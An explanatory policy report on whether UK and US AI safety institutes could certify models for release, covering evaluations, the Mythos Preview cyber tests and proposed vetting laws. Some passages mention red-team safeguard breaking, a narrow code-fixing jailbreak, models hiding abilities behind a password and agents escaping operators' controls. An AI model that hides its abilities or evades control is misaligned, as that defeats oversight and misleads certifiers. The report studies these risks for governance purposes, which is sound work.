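# Whether AI Safety and Security Institutes Can Certify Models for Release

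## What the institutes do now and what a release certificate would add

AI safety and security institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, and study their risks. Britain and the United States each founded one in 2023. Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have formed similar bodies, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). British and American staff often test models before the public can use them, a practice called pre-deployment evaluation. Neither institute approves or rejects models. The staff give their findings to the company that developed the model, which decides what to do about them.

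A release certificate is a formal statement by a responsible body that a model has met a stated requirement for release. Governments issue or recognise such statements for medicines, aircraft and electrical goods, and some politicians and researchers want the same for AI. The hardest models to certify are those that anyone can download and alter, because the developer cannot take them back if the certificate turns out to be wrong.

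### How the two institutes arose

The British institute began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team inside government that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and his technology secretary announced in April 2023. The New York Times traces the idea to a meeting that year at 10 Downing Street, where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Sunak that the pace of their field had surprised them. In November 2023 Sunak hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave it three functions: evaluating advanced AI systems, doing basic safety research, and sharing information among companies, governments and the public. By February 2024 its staff had begun testing models before release.

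The US AI Safety Institute dates from the same year. It sat within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency of the Department of Commerce, and signed its first formal agreements with developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to the EA Crux Project's online reference page *US AI Safety Institute*. The two institutes had agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share their research. Late that year they jointly evaluated Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before deployment, and UK AISI's record of its work lists both evaluations.

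Both governments then renamed their institutes, and the American government also changed its institute's job. In February 2025 DSIT renamed its body the AI Security Institute and added a team on criminal misuse. Say reported in *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* that the department said the name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications. Critics had already accused the government of losing interest in safety. The institute kept the initials AISI, and "UK AISI" distinguishes it from its American counterpart. In a letter that year DSIT stressed the institute's work with defence scientists and the National Cyber Security Centre, but also the need to look beyond present security risks. The research agenda changed less than the name. Bias and discrimination, which ministers listed in 2023 among the things to evaluate, are absent from the examples of research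 that UK AISI gave in mid-2026, but work on keeping AI systems under human control is still included.

The United States went further in June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that officials had used national security as cover for censorship and regulation, and he made the center industry's main point of contact in government for testing. Its tasks included developing voluntary standards, making voluntary agreements with developers, evaluating rival countries' systems, and resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

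The American office was renamed again in autumn 2026, this time because of a change in federal terminology. On 29 September President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which the order defines to cover the same technologies, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The office became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The task list on its official web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is close to Lutnick's 2025 list with the vocabulary updated. The office has been part of NIST under all three names, and this report calls it the US center.

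The UK government broke up DSIT, UK AISI's parent department, in July 2026 and moved AI policy, along with engagement with the institute, to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, according to MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026). The institute's website still named DSIT at the end of November. The move puts UK AISI's work closer to the prime minister but gives the institute no power over developers.

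The same is true of the US center's recent output. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and reported that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). In October it joined two other federal agencies in issuing ten practices for handling incidents in which AI agents escape their operators' controls during training or testing. ExecutiveGov describes all ten as voluntary. In November it asked for public comment on a draft about measuring uplift, the extra ability an AI system gives its user. The announcement, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is about how to test well, and developers may ignore the advice without penalty.

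### Evaluation, certification, licensing, accreditation and regulation

Debates about AI often confuse evaluation, certification, accreditation, licensing and regulation, and the example of a British gas boiler helps to separate them. Evaluation produces measurements, such as how much carbon monoxide the boiler gives off when engineers fire it in a laboratory. In certification, a certification body compares those measurements with a written standard and formally states that the design meets it. Accreditation is the check that the laboratory and the certification body are competent, which the United Kingdom Accreditation Service carries out in Britain. Licensing means permission without which an activity is illegal. For example, only an engineer on the Gas Safe Register may lawfully fit the boiler in a customer's home. Regulation is the whole set of binding duties and their enforcement, including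 the rule that nobody may sell the boiler without the certificate and the power of officials to order a dangerous model off the market.

Both institutes evaluate models. Certification would also require someone to judge the results against a standard. It could be voluntary, with developers free to seek a certificate to reassure customers or to release a model without one. A gate is stricter because it legally bars a model's release until a body has approved it, like the licence in the boiler example. Governments could start a voluntary certificate without legislation, but a gate needs a statute and a regulator, which is a body with legal power to set or enforce duties on companies.

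What a certificate would have to cover depends heavily on how the developer releases the model. The developer of a hosted model runs the model on its own computers, and customers send requests to it. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify it.

The difference matters because of safeguards, the measures meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help. Developers train a model to refuse certain requests, screen its inputs and outputs with separate filters, and watch for suspicious accounts. UK AISI employs a red team, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, and The New York Times reported that its members got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The institute has found major gaps in the safeguards of every leading model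 it has tested. The developer of a hosted model can repair these gaps, and UK AISI's testers describe companies doing so. A developer that has published the weights cannot, because its filters and account checks run only on its own servers, users can train the refusals away, and copies are already on other people's machines. Z.ai, a Chinese company, published the weights of its GLM-5.2 model on 16 June 2026, and the US center's assessment came after that release.

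Testers therefore assess separately what a model can do and how hard it is to make it do so against the developer's wishes. To assess what it can do, they often want the safeguards out of the way, and NIST says developers frequently give the US center models with safeguards reduced or removed. Such a test measures a worst case for a hosted model, but it comes closer to the ordinary condition of an open-weight model, since any determined user can try to remove the safeguards.

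### The five parts of a release certificate

A certificate that means anything needs five things behind it, and the boiler has all of them.

1. A written requirement. The standard for the boiler states a limit on carbon monoxide. For an AI model the requirement might be that a skilled team with a stated amount of time and computing power fails to extract usable instructions for a weapon.
2. A test that shows whether the product meets the requirement, with a procedure that another laboratory could repeat.
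3. A body that decides. Someone has to look at the results, say yes or no, and answer for the decision.
4. A consequence of failing. The maker of a failed boiler may not sell it. For a model the consequence could be a delay, a narrower release, or only the public fact that the model failed.
5. A rule for withdrawal. The certificate lapses if the maker changes the design or if new evidence shows a danger that the tests missed.

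A requirement is weaker without a body to enforce it. In October 2026 the British AI minister noted in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) that Parliament had passed laws to protect children in the mills, but that these achieved little until 1833, when the state created factory inspectors who could enforce them. The institutes are now closer to the opposite situation, in which capable inspectors have no agreed limit to inspect against.

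### One evaluation from start to finish

UK AISI's work on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is a good case because the institute had early access, published quickly and reported its methods in some detail. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April but kept it from general release, fearing that people could use it to find and exploit flaws in computer networks worldwide. Anthropic voluntarily gave UK AISI access for safety testing, making it the only government body outside the United States to get such access. The institute published its findings six days after the announcement. The published evaluation does not specify the terms of access or whether Anthropic had reduced the model's safeguards. UK AISI's staff directed the model to attack and gave it access to the test networks, so the results show what it could do when told to, not whether it would attack unprompted.

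UK AISI used two kinds of exercise, described in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In one, called capture-the-flag, the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. UK AISI sorts these tasks into four levels of difficulty, from technical non-expert to expert, and averages five runs. To limit how long the model could work, each run was capped at 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) at the two easier levels and 50 million at the two harder ones. No model could complete the expert tasks before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73 per cent of the time.

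Capture-the-flag tasks test skills one by one, but a real intrusion requires many in sequence. To test this, the institute had built "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network in which an attacker must take 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. UK AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them. With up to 100 million tokens per attempt, Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6. The seven incomplete attempts averaged about 18 steps, only slightly above the older model's average. Ten attempts are also too few to estimate the success rate precisely, and a standard 95 per cent interval around 3 in 10 runs from roughly 11 to 60 per cent.

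AISI concluded that the model could at least attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself once somebody had given it access to the network. The testers declined to say whether it could break into a well-defended one, because their simulated networks had no active defenders and lacked common defensive software, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. Mythos Preview did not complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which represents an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the result is little evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. Performance was still rising at the limit of 100 million tokens, so the testers expected a larger token budget to produce better results, which makes the score a lower bound on the model's ability.

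This evaluation supplied little more than the test, one of the five parts. The test was partial because it measured cyber-attack ability on undefended networks, and the findings did not include how well Anthropic's safeguards held. UK AISI had no written requirement, such as a maximum number of steps a model could complete and still be released, so a result of 3 in 10 was neither a pass nor a fail. UK AISI also had no say in the release decision and could not have stopped a general release. Anthropic announced its decision to hold the model back six days before the findings appeared.

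There was also no rule for withdrawal, and within weeks new test results showed the need for one. In May, UK AISI tested a later checkpoint (saved version) of the same model. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that it finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on "The Last Ones" could be partly luck, but completing "Cooling Tower" is harder to attribute to luck. If a certifier had relied in April on the model's failure to complete "Cooling Tower", the certificate would have been out of date in about a month, while the product was still offered under the same name.

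The gaps extend beyond this model. In November 2026 the House of Commons committee that covers business and technology listed ten weaknesses in British safeguards, several of which closely match these gaps. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* summarises them as no agreed thresholds for unacceptable risk, no independent check on developers' safety claims, no power to halt an unsafe release, and too little protection where a release cannot be reversed. Developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but the evidence showed that each company applies its own threshold and judges for itself whether it has met it.

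### What UK AISI was set up to do

DSIT left these parts out deliberately. In the founding paper it wrote that "The Institute is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation." Ministers added that the institute's evaluations would not aim to designate any system as "safe" and that it would not be responsible for release decisions. Their definition of an evaluation excludes a pass or fail result. They expected the findings to help developers and governments make better decisions, and they hoped the work would give early warning of the worst risks.

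Those sentences rest on two reasons, and the second is the stronger objection to certification. The first is that Sunak's government did not want a new regulator, though a later Parliament can create one. The second is that, as DSIT conceded, evaluations might not find the full extent of a model's abilities or establish that its safeguards work, and legislation cannot fix that. UK AISI's leaders still hold a version of this view. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reported on a letter from the institute's directors to Prime Minister Andy Burnham, dated 29 November 2026, which said that present safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems.

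Still, a certificate could state only that a model met a particular requirement in a particular test on a particular date, without declaring the model safe. The founding paper leaves some room for this. In it, DSIT listed methods for verifying that developers comply with regulations in the UK or elsewhere among possible research projects. This suggests that ministers could imagine the institute making tools for compliance checks, even though they refused to give it the job of passing judgement. Narayan has since said that UK AISI will take a significant part in shaping technical standards. That would help to supply the written requirement, but it leaves open who would apply it.

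There are three main positions on whether the institutes should certify models for release. The first is that they should, because they already have the testers and a working relationship with the developers. The second is that they should supply the evidence while another body decides, either a regulator or an independent verification organization, a private body that government licenses to check developers' safety claims. The third is that testing should stay voluntary, because developers cooperate more readily with testers who cannot block a release and because the tests are not yet good enough to support a formal verdict.

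## The case for making the institutes certifiers

A government that wanted a public certifier for AI models would normally have to hire people who can test the models, persuade developers to hand the models over before release, and clear staff to read secret intelligence about weapons and hacking. Britain and the United States have already done much of this in setting up their institutes. Advocates of certification want these institutes to also decide whether models can be released.

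Secret intelligence matters because a model's danger depends partly on who might use it and what they lack. Suppose an intelligence agency knows that a terrorist group has the materials for a weapon but cannot complete one step in making it. Testers who know this can check whether the model supplies the missing step, which an outside auditor probably would not know to look for.

A public certifier would also have to defend its decisions. Members of Parliament could question the minister responsible for a bad certificate, and a congressional committee could call the head of an American agency to testify. At present, legislators usually have no official decision to question.

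### Compulsory vetting through the US center

In *Check Before Launch* (2026), a memo for the centre-left Washington think tank Third Way, Sexton argues for compulsory vetting of the most powerful models and names the US center as one of two bodies that could do it. His precedents are cars, medicines and nuclear technology. Cars are a poor example, since American carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards. Medicines and reactors fit better, because selling a medicine or running a reactor requires a federal agency's approval. An AI developer can stop submitting its models whenever it likes, and Sexton says Americans would never tolerate that in another industry with similar hazards.

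Sexton also argues that the government can already block a model but has no regular process for doing so. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, an order that Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) described as unprecedented. Some people fear that certification would give officials a standing veto over releases. Sexton replies, "That is already the status quo", and wants legislation to make it predictable. His argument is persuasive for hosted models but less so for open-weight ones. Anthropic could obey the order by switching its models off, but the publisher of an open-weight model cannot do that, so requiring certification before such models are released would give the government a new power.

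In Sexton's scheme, the US center would block models that pose unacceptably high risks and let safer ones be released to the public. He calls it "an obvious choice" because evaluating models is already its job. It would have less trouble than a private company in using classified information. It also sits in the same department as the Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports of advanced AI chips. Sexton does not say how high a risk is unacceptable. He wants Congress to make the center develop standard safety procedures, and the center would presumably have to set the limit as part of that work.

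He lists eight attributes that any vetting regime should have, whoever runs it. Vetting should be mandatory for every developer that releases frontier models in the United States, with frontier models defined by training volume and capability. Independent evaluators should answer the question "Is this model safe to release?" before launch, and models should also be evaluated during development and after release. Trusted defenders of critical infrastructure should get access first. Any decision to block or release a model should have a time limit and be reversible as far as possible. The evaluations should be as public as practicable, and the rules should be light enough not to deter responsible competitors. The evaluators should consult the intelligence agencies, the Department of Homeland Security and other agencies that hold relevant secrets.

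Some of these are hard to combine. If officials refuse a model because of classified information, they cannot fully explain the refusal to the developer or the public. With open-weight models, officials can also reverse a decision to block a release, but not a decision to allow one.

Sexton concedes two drawbacks, slowness and the concentration of power in the executive branch. Developers release new models every few months, whereas agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can take years, or even decades if the rules are too strict. He cites a sunscreen ingredient that the FDA approved in 2026 after years of use in Europe and Asia. A president could also use authority over releases to punish or favour particular companies for reasons other than safety. Britain would face a similar problem now that AI policy sits in the Cabinet Office. Sexton does not claim to have solved either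 problem, and partly because of them he presents licensed private verifiers as an equally serious option. In the memo, he therefore argues firmly for compulsory vetting but more tentatively for giving the job to the center.

### A developer's support for a gate

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) shows that at least one leading developer accepts the principle. While objecting to the June order, the company wrote that government should have "the ability to block unsafe deployments" through a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts. It did not say which body should hold this power, and a new regulator or a licensed private verifier might meet those conditions as well as the US center could.

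The same statement bears on what a certifier could reasonably demand. Anthropic said that the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and its own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, and that nobody found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets round the safeguards across a wide range of hacking tasks. The company understood that the government had acted on a narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It added that perfect resistance is probably impossible for any developer at present, and that the government's standard, if applied to everyone, would essentially halt new releases.

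Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but UK AISI's own attacks on safeguards support the same conclusion. Every model would fail a requirement that nobody can get past its safeguards, so a usable requirement would have to limit the attacker's time and resources.

The episode also gives developers a self-interested reason to want a certifier. The testing before the launch did not protect Anthropic, because none of the testers had made a decision the company could rely on. A certificate backed by statute could require officials to produce new evidence before overturning it.

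### The approval model from aircraft and medicines

*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) had already set out a detailed plan for such a process, adapted from the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) procedure for approving new aircraft designs, with additions from the way the FDA approves medicines. The general idea was older. The lawyer Andrew Tutt published "An FDA for Algorithms" in 2017, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate in 2023 that his company supported licensing requirements. Salvador's certifier is a hypothetical Federal AI Administration inside the Department of Energy, not the US center, though he says the scheme would work with an existing agency or a new one.

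Its basic rule is that a developer may not release a covered model, or even train it, without the regulator's permission. There are five stages:

| Stage | What the developer submits | What the regulator decides |
|---|---|---|
| Ideation | The computing power it plans to use in training | Whether the model is large enough to need approval |
| Before training | The model's design and data, a timetable, predicted abilities at set points in training, safety measures and site security | Whether training may start |
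| Training | Test results at those points, a plan of experiments and the finished model | Which requirements the model must meet, and whether the plan would show that it meets them |
| Showing compliance | Experimental results and arguments for each requirement | Whether the developer may release the model, and on what conditions |
| After release | Incident reports and notice of changes made to fix safety problems | Whether to keep, suspend or revoke the certificate |

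The developer carries the burden of proof throughout and may not release the model until it has shown that the model meets every requirement. A board of independent machine-learning experts and senior officials judges the evidence. If the model falls short, the developer can run more experiments, change the model, or ask for permission to release it in a narrower way. Changing the model means repeating a large sample of the tests.

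The institutes' staff now run evaluations themselves. In Salvador's scheme, the developer would do most of the testing and officials would repeat a representative sample, much as the FAA's own pilots fly some of the test flights. He would give officials full access to the model, let them build up a set of private tests, and have them consider not telling the developer which experiments they will repeat.

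Such precautions are necessary because a developer that supplies its own evidence can falsify it. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a fraud charge over its 737 MAX aircraft. AI developers would have subtler methods. Researchers have shown that a model can imitate a weaker one unless the user supplies a password, so officials might certify a model without discovering its full abilities. Catching this takes expert testers, whom the institutes already employ and a new agency would have to recruit.

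Salvador would apply the process only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps of training. No known model had passed that limit when he wrote. He admits that the limit would become outdated. Citing a forecast by Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, he says the cost of training a model with the abilities expected at that limit would fall from over $150 million in 2024 to $1 million by 2028. If the regulator kept the limit unchanged, some dangerous models would fall below it, and many small developers would be able to afford to train models above it.

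To save time, the regulator would write the requirements while the model was still training and check the model against them afterwards. The FDA's record gives some hope that reviews can get faster, since its median review time for new drugs fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022. But eleven months would still be far too long for a model that its developer may replace within the year. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, consider approval regulation legally sound in general, but they say that Congress would have to authorise it and expect the limits on agency rulemaking to be among its largest obstacles.

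### What would play the part of a clinical trial

The comparison with medicines is weakest when the certifier has to decide. Before a drug trial starts, its designers fix the outcome they will measure, such as deaths within a year. They then compare patients who took the drug with patients who did not. Aircraft rules are just as definite. For example, a two-engine airliner must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2 per cent once it is 400 feet above the runway.

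Salvador offers no comparable list for AI. He recommends that officials make each requirement specific and testable, and the list complete enough to justify release. He rates both writing the list and proving compliance with it as "deep" challenges, his most serious category. The FDA can draw on more than a century of harms and near-harms to estimate risks, while AI regulators would have very little such history. They might also base standards on the worst accident so far and fail to guard against a worse one.

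The nearest equivalent to a drug trial is an uplift study, the subject of the US center's draft of November 2026. Researchers give one group of people the model and another group ordinary tools, then compare how many in each complete a task. They can't ask volunteers to make a real pathogen, so the task has to be a harmless stand-in. Drug regulators also accept stand-ins, such as blood pressure in place of strokes, but long experience with patients connects those two. No such experience connects a harmless laboratory exercise with a biological attack.

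Simulated cyber-attacks and timed attempts to break safeguards could also supply endpoints, once somebody had set a failing score.

A drug also keeps the same composition after approval, whereas a model can change through further training. As a partial answer, Salvador says testers should use whatever methods people will have after release, and suggests including further training if the developer plans to publish the weights. The certificate would then have to cover versions of the model that nobody has made yet.

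Advocates can reply that American drug approval began before the science behind it was mature. In 1937 the company S.E. Massengill checked a new liquid medicine for flavour, appearance and fragrance and shipped 633 crates of it. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The law gave the FDA only 60 days to refuse, and until Congress changed it in 1962, the agency could not demand trials of whether a drug worked, which are now a central part of approval. Mark and Scher add that Congress created the FAA in response to a mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon in 1956, and they warn that waiting for a similar disaster with AI may mean acting too late.

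The reply works only for a modest kind of gate. The 1938 law could do some good at once because laboratories already knew how to test for poisons. Nobody had tested the medicine for toxicity until doctors reported deaths, and then an American Medical Association laboratory found the diethylene glycol. An AI gate could likewise start with dangers that testers can already measure, such as the ability to carry out known kinds of cyber-attack. That would fall well short of answering Sexton's question of whether a model is safe to release, because the question also covers dangers, such as a system escaping human control, for which no test is as dependable as the one for diethylene glycol.

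Mistakes with open-weight models would also be harder to correct. In 1937 the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists and recovered the remaining 234 gallons of the medicine. Nobody can recover published weights, so a certifier would need stronger evidence before the first release than the FDA asked for in 1938.

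## The case for letting another body decide

Many people who want compulsory checks on AI models would have the institutes or other specialists run the tests, but would leave the final decision to a body with legal powers. The boiler trade already works roughly this way, since the engineers who measure carbon monoxide cannot order a design off the market.

Testing models takes researchers, computing power and the freedom to publish awkward results, while ruling on releases takes a statute, lawyers, an appeals procedure and the willingness to defend decisions in court. Separating the two jobs can also help testers report their results honestly. When Claude Mythos Preview did better in May 2026 than it had in April, UK AISI's staff could simply report the new result because they had no certificate to defend.

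### A dedicated regulator

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research group and not a government institute, made this case for Britain in July 2026. It wants a dedicated AI regulator that can compel developers to open their models for testing, set conditions for public release, and intervene when harms come to light. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), the group credits UK AISI with world-class technical capacity. But the testers rely on companies' voluntary cooperation, and their work is not connected to regulatory action, which leaves a gap between identifying a risk and preventing it.

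If UK AISI's staff found a way round a model's safeguards, a regulator with the proposed powers could attach a condition to the release, such as requiring the company to keep the model on its own servers until it fixes the problem. UK AISI would continue testing without becoming a regulator itself. The regulator could weigh UK AISI's findings alongside other evidence, such as incident reports.

eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that British ministers have not taken up the idea, and that the AI minister defends voluntary testing but has declined to rule out a law.

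*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) had earlier outlined how such a system could develop in steps. Developers would begin by sharing the results of their own safety tests. Independent testers, including the institutes, would then run theirs, with access to the model and perhaps to its weights. In time, regulators could use that evidence to decide whether to authorise the release of a potentially high-risk model. If the results were poor, the regulator could ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training on different data instead of banning the model.

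Belfield would also give developers a strong reason to take part. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of advanced chips, and governments could allow only companies that accept oversight to accumulate them. He concedes that the plan depends on progress continuing to come mainly from more computing power. If better algorithms, or training spread across many small sites, reduced the need for giant data centres, governments would lose much of this leverage.

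The European Union already has an official body with strong powers over models, but it does not separate testing from ruling. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models in the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Its AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model, or the Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can require the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines run up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Belfield counts the AI Office as a member of the international network of safety institutes, which makes it the closest existing example of an institute backed by enforcement powers.

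Even so, the Commission does not approve models before release. The company judges for itself whether it has met the law's requirements and puts the model on the market, and officials may investigate afterwards. The law still constrains companies, because it requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a company that expects a large fine may hold a model back. After release, the Commission can make a company change or switch off a hosted model, but a recall order does little once people have downloaded a model's weights.

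### The Energy Department

A new testing programme in a different department would also separate the ruling from the US center. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed this in September 2025 in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Their bill would create an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy and make it compulsory for developers whose models take more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Developers would have to hand over materials such as code, training data and model weights on request. Anyone who released a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

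The choice of the Energy Department makes sense for the gravest dangers because it runs the national laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. It therefore has staff with security clearances, secure buildings and some of the world's largest supercomputers. Salvador chose the same department for his hypothetical AI regulator.

Despite the fines, the bill is weaker than the kind of gate Salvador proposed. It would make testing compulsory and bar a release if the developer refused to take part, but not if the model did badly. A company could receive an alarming report and release its model anyway. The bill postpones the choice of who decides on releases by giving the Secretary of Energy about a year to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight.

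Under the bill, which has not become law, the US center would keep its voluntary agreements and its work on standards but would no longer be the government's main tester of the largest models. Two federal teams would be testing the same models, and the center's staff might well move to the team whose tests developers could not refuse.

### Licensed private verifiers

A third group of proposals would have private companies do the checking. The government would license independent verification organizations, the developer would hire one, and officials would step in if the verifier reported a serious danger. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, argues that this avoids writing detailed technical standards into law, where they would soon go out of date. The American government already uses private testers, for example in NIST's programme for validating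 encryption products.

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It covered subjects from workforce training to international standards and would have overridden some state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. On 23 July the two introduced a narrower version, the FRONTIER Act, which concentrates on the most powerful models.

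The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as one that takes more than 10²⁶ operations to train, counting later fine-tuning by the developer. It would require a licensed verifier only for "very large" developers, those that over three years have taken in more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Its sponsors say the spending test spares smaller companies needless red tape (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*).

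The verifier would judge whether the company's safety plan, management, monitoring and remedies keep catastrophic risk acceptable. Catastrophic risk means the chance that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a biological attack or a model evading its developer's control. The risk is acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it. This gives the verifier a written requirement, the first of the five parts of a release certificate, but the requirement is very loose. Suppose a model would speed up drug research for millions of patients and slightly raise the chance of a deadly laboratory-made epidemic. Two competent verifiers could disagree about whether the benefits outweigh the risk, and the definition would not show which was right.

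Once a verifier is at work, the bill sets these deadlines:

| What has to happen | Who does it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A full assessment, sent to the Commerce Department and the developer together | Verifier | At least every six months |
| A written reply listing the fixes made or planned | Developer | 14 days after receiving the assessment |
| An opinion on whether those fixes are adequate | Verifier | 7 days after the reply |
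| A report to the Commerce Department, including that opinion | Developer | 30 days after receiving the assessment |
| An extra report, if new information has overtaken an earlier finding | Verifier | 7 days after reaching that view |
| A warning to the Commerce Secretary of an imminent catastrophic risk | Verifier | 72 hours after reaching that view |

The extra report comes close to the withdrawal rule that the Mythos Preview evaluation lacked. But nobody has to approve a model before its release. The developer must publish its own report on each new model, but may do so on the day of release, and its verifier might not assess the model until months later. Sexton's central criticism of both versions is that they leave out the judgement he thinks matters most, whether to block a given model. A poor assessment would not stop a release either. The developer has to state what it intends to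 do and the verifier has to comment, but the bill sets no penalty for leaving the problem unsolved. The government's later rules might add one, since the bill calls for provisions on when corrective action is mandatory.

An emergency order from the Secretary of Commerce can stop a release. The Secretary may act on a verifier's 72-hour warning or on other evidence. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but a provisional order can take effect as soon as the developer receives it. A provisional order lasts 45 days at most. To keep the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order with written reasons. That order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after making a new finding. A developer can demand a hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the provisional order. Breaking an order can cost $10 million a day, and a wilful breach can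 mean up to ten years in prison.

This would also become the only legal way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would partly provide the transparent process that Anthropic asked for after the June 2026 order against Fable 5. Officials might still try to avoid the procedure by justifying an order on other grounds, such as trade policy.

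For open-weight models, an order also covers versions that people make by altering the original model's weights, and later models that learn in substantial part from the original model's outputs. It binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows about the order and acts together with them. A stranger who downloads the weights and works alone does not clearly fall into any of those groups, and officials would have trouble finding such people anyway. The order is therefore most useful before the weights are released, but the bill does not require an assessment at that stage. Releasing weights counts as a substantial change to a model, so the department could use a planned release as a reason to demand an extra assessment if it learned of the plan in time.

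The size limits also leave a gap. Z.ai, the Chinese company that published the weights of GLM-5.2, almost certainly has far less than $5 billion in revenue, so it would not need a verifier. The Secretary could still issue an order against a smaller developer whose model passes the computing limit, but there would be no licensed verifier monitoring the company and no 72-hour warning. The bill lets officials raise the limits but not lower them, even though Salvador's figures suggest that training at 10²⁶ operations is getting much cheaper.

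### State audit laws and the fate of the bills

The states have moved faster than Congress. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and explain how they use outside assessors, but does not require them to hire any. Illinois went further in 2026 with SB 315, which introduced outside audits. The FRONTIER Act would require similar annual audits of developers with at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years and more than $50 million in revenue.

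An audit of this sort is narrower than a verifier's assessment. The auditor checks whether a company follows its own framework, so a company can pass even if its framework lets it release a model that can help with a biological weapon. The verifier is supposed to judge whether the framework is good enough. Neither decides whether a particular model should be released.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the clause's targets. The June draft would have limited the override to three years, but the July bill has no end date. The override could reduce safety somewhat in the short run. A developer could go without a verifier for up to a year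 after the department licensed the first one with room for new clients, and the department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. If officials used all of that time and issued a licence the next day, companies could go about eighteen months without a verifier while states could add no new audit duties.

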